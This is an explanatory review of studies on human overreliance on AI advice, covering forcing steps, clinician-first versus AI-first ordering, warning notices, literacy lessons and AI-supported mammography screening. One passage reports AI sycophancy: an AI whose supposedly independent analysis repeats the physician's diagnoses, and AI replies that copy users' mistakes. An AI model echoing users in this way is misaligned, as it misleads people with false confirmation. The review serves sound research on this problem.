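A physician who writes down a diagnosis before reading the system's recommendation can compare the two. The physician has already finished searching for evidence, so the advice can't influence that search, and a disagreement gives them a specific reason to look again. Designers call a required step like this a cognitive forcing function because it makes people think before they can continue.

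*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested ways of delaying an AI's suggestion with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at a picture of a meal, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or click to request it. The table shows how accurately participants chose the ingredient.

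| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost because of wrong suggestions. But overall accuracy barely changed, so people with a forcing step must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Since three of every 12 suggestions were wrong, accuracy on the other nine must have fallen from about 72% to 67%.

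Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. If both effects stayed the same, forcing steps would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 21% of suggestions were wrong. Below that rate they would lower accuracy, although an employer might accept that if missing an error did far more harm than rejecting a correct suggestion.

Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex than the other designs (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also reported slightly less trust in these designs and slightly less desire to use them, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could therefore pick the one with which users miss more errors.

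The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy demanding thought. When Buçinca and colleagues scored the replacement as well as the ingredient, these people improved from 2% to 11% on questions where the AI was wrong. Other people improved from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant.

### Forcing steps for longer documents

Choosing an ingredient is a small decision with one right answer. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that most earlier research on overreliance used multiple-choice decisions like this, whereas office workers often have to judge several pages of text.

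In a January 2026 paper, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues tested forcing steps on AI-written text. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, including an analysis of product reviews and a summary of a news article. For each task, an AI showed a plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. Before giving feedback on the draft, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

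People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and people who answered the what-if question accepted the most. Only the difference between these two groups was significant, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the steps is better than just clicking "Proceed". Participants still considered the what-if question more helpful.

The accuracy results are harder to interpret. In the raw figures, people who looked for assumptions gave the most accurate feedback, but in an adjusted analysis their odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of people with no forcing step. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, so they may have reversed the outcome coding in one of them.

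These participants saw the draft and rated whether it was ready to use before they reached the forcing step, so the draft could already have influenced them. The experiment therefore tests the effect of reflecting on advice, and provides little evidence about forming a judgement before seeing it.

Judging before seeing the AI's output is less practical for an office worker than for a radiologist. A radiologist has to look at the image anyway, so recording an opinion takes little extra time. A worker who asks for a summary of a forty-page report wants to avoid reading it, and forming a complete view first would use up most of the time saved. It would be quicker to look up and write down the two or three most important figures before opening the summary.

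### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

If judging first protects people from wrong advice, clinicians should do better when the AI gives its opinion second. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), compared the two orders with 70 US physicians. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case, compare its view with the physician's and criticise both. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered with their usual resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise their answers.

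| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with their usual resources | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians scored higher with the AI than with the usual resources, whether they saw it first or second. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

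The results of Everett and colleagues' trial don't contradict those of Buçinca and colleagues. The AI in the trial was usually right, so physicians who followed it closely scored well, and the researchers planted no errors that would reveal how often physicians accepted wrong advice. The AI-second group provides some evidence on this, because its members answered both before and after consulting the AI. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. The rises added up to 102 points and the falls to 13. Consulting the AI was clearly worthwhile on these cases, but it made some answers worse.

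Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 seconds when it went second. The difference was not significant, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when Everett and colleagues excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute or so is reasonable for a difficult diagnosis, though it would add up over a day of routine questions.

Letting the physician go first also influenced the AI, because physicians in that group submitted their own answers together with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A physician who sees this agreement may take it as confirmation when the AI has only repeated their view. Designers could prevent this by having the AI analyse the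 case before it receives the physician's answer.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, found a similar problem in multi-turn conversations. Users' mistakes spread into the AI's replies, which made both its feedback and the users' final answers worse. Workers who form their own judgement before consulting the AI should therefore leave it out of their request.

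Some tools offer suggestions before clinicians have time to form a first judgement. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes consultations in which suggestions appeared while physicians were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses.

### Notices and lessons

The easiest remedy to implement is the warning that appears under many chat windows. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested it with 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, students chose between two diagnoses, then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, arguing for the one they had not chosen. Half the students also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

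Students changed their diagnosis in 15.3% of cases without the warning and 15.9% with it. The estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the rate of changes. Kıyak and colleagues also made the cases ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses, so the trial measures how readily students defer to ChatGPT but can't show how many of its errors they miss.

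These students were already sceptical. They gave the advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier research, so a warning could do little to make them more careful. Committing to an answer before seeing the advice may have contributed to their scepticism. The warning might do more for people who see the assistant's answer first and trust it, but this trial didn't test that.

Stronger appeals for scepticism don't necessarily work better. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with help from an AI whose advice gradually got worse. Urging participants to be sceptical did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

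Lessons about how AI works have had mixed results. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), 36 Estonian school pupils read a text about ChatGPT. The version given to 19 of them also covered how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, and took about three and a half minutes longer to read. All the pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong.

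| | Short introduction only | With the AI-literacy lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted (miss rate) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right recommendations rejected (false alarm rate) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | 0.51 | 0.15 |

Only the rise in false alarms was statistically significant. The values of d′ and c, calculated here from the group averages, suggest that the lesson made pupils more willing to reject any recommendation without helping them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. With so few pupils, the apparent fall in d′ could be due to chance. The puzzles also made rejection unusually risky, because pupils who rejected ChatGPT's answer had to choose from a list that no longer contained it. Anyone who rejected a right answer therefore got the puzzle wrong.

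Taking more time did not solve the problem either. Students who spent longer on the wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but those who spent longer on the correct ones also rejected more of them.

Puppart and Aru cite other studies with better results. In one, a brief warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance. In another, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), reminders to verify the answers reduced both overreliance and underreliance. People could learn when to be suspicious from the warning about unfamiliar data, but not from a general account of how ChatGPT works.

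Longer lessons may also help more. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found, in a study of 116 pupils, that those who took a two-hour workshop judged an AI's answers to science questions more accurately. Koyuturk and colleagues' lessons on AI and on writing requests led the AI to copy fewer of the users' mistakes, though it still copied some. Neither result shows how long the benefit lasts. The physicians in the Qazi trial had completed 20 hours of training, but wrong advice still misled them.

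### Changing who reads what

A different approach, from mammography screening, is to change how people and AI divide the work. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram, and a further discussion settles doubtful cases. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the job as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. People tend to miss rare targets in these conditions.

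In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI gave every examination a risk score. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The radiologists also saw the AI's findings.

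Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% reduction in the radiologists' reading workload. Excluding discussions of doubtful cases, this implies that only about one examination in eight had a second reading.

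These results don't mean that radiologists catch the AI's errors. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists did badly when the suggested rating was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that those figures don't apply directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The following example shows how both findings can still be true. An AI scores 900 of 1,000 cancers as high risk and the other 100 as low risk. The totals match the Swedish detection rates, but the other numbers are invented.

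| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI score high | 900 | 682 | 774 |
| AI score low | 100 | 56 | 31 |
| Total | 1,000 | 738 | 805 |

With AI support, the radiologists find 92 more of the cancers that the AI scores highly. They find 25 fewer of those it scores as low risk, because only one person reads these scans and the low score may reassure that person. The programme saves lives overall even though the radiologists miss more of the AI's errors. The women whose cancers are among the 25 are worse off, and the overall detection rate does not show these missed cancers.

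*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows that AI support can also lower the number of cancers radiologists find. In this laboratory study, radiologists read 758 examinations, half of them cancer cases, both with and without AI.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, out of 379 | 307 (81%) | 284 (75%) |
| Cancer-free examinations correctly cleared, out of 379 | 255 (67%) | 326 (86%) |

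With AI, the radiologists found 16 cancers that they had missed without it, but missed 39 that they had found without it. They also raised 71 fewer false alarms. The researchers had set the AI to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. Radiologists facing a set full of cancers probably became more suspicious than usual, and the AI's more sparing marks may have made them less so. This is one reason not to predict an AI's effect in a clinic from a laboratory set like this one.

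The Swedish trial changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so its results can't separate the two effects. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another study, which kept the two changes separate. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as an independent third reader. If its score was above a set level, the case went to the discussion even if neither radiologist had been concerned. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. Because the radiologists didn't see the score, a wrong low score couldn't lead them to dismiss a suspicion.

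An office could sort its work similarly. One person might check routine letters, while two people separately check figures that an assistant took from scanned tables. The office would need to test this sorting, because errors in the supposedly easy work would get the fewest checks.

### The cost of too many prompts

In hospitals, people stop responding to warnings that appear too often, a problem known as alert fatigue. Goddard lists excessive alerts, unsuitable advice and interruptions to prescribing among the suggested reasons clinicians disregard decision support. The attentional account of complacency also predicts that people will stop responding to frequent warnings, because dismissing one usually does no harm.

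How many errors prompts can help catch depends on how many errors they cover and how often workers take them seriously. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong. A prompt on every answer covers all 50 errors, but if workers take only one prompt in five seriously, they will reconsider 10 of the wrong answers. A prompt on the 150 most doubtful answers might cover only 30 errors, but if workers take 80% of these rarer prompts seriously, they will reconsider 24. At 20 seconds each, the 150 prompts take 50 minutes, compared with more than five and a half hours for all 1,000.

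The same risk applies to forcing steps. A worker who must record a judgement before every answer may soon type anything just to continue. Most of the experiments above lasted a single session, so they could not show whether this happens. An employer could find out by tracking how long workers spend on the step and how often their recorded judgement matches the source.

### The remedies compared

In the table, misses and false alarms describe how people treated the AI's answers, not cancers missed or wrongly suspected. The table notes where a trial measured something else.

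| Remedy | Setting | Effect on misses | Effect on false alarms | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Can make mistakes" notice | 186 medical students, ambiguous cases | Not measured; students gave way to ChatGPT equally often | Not measured | Almost none |
| Short AI-literacy text | 36 school pupils, maths puzzles | 56% to 49%, not significant | 19% to 37% | About 3.5 minutes, once |
| Forcing step before the decision | 199 people online, choosing ingredients | 64% to 48% | Small rise, inferred from overall accuracy | An extra answer, wait or click each time |
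| Question about assumptions after seeing a draft | 214 people, writing tasks | No significant change compared with no step | No significant change | One short question per task |
| Physician answers, then consults the AI | 70 physicians, written cases | Not measured; scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 | Not measured | About a minute more per case than with the AI first, not significant |
| AI score decides between one reader and two | About 106,000 women, breast screening | Not measured; cancers detected rose from 73.8% to 80.5% | Not measured; no more false alarms about cancer | 44% less reading in interim results |
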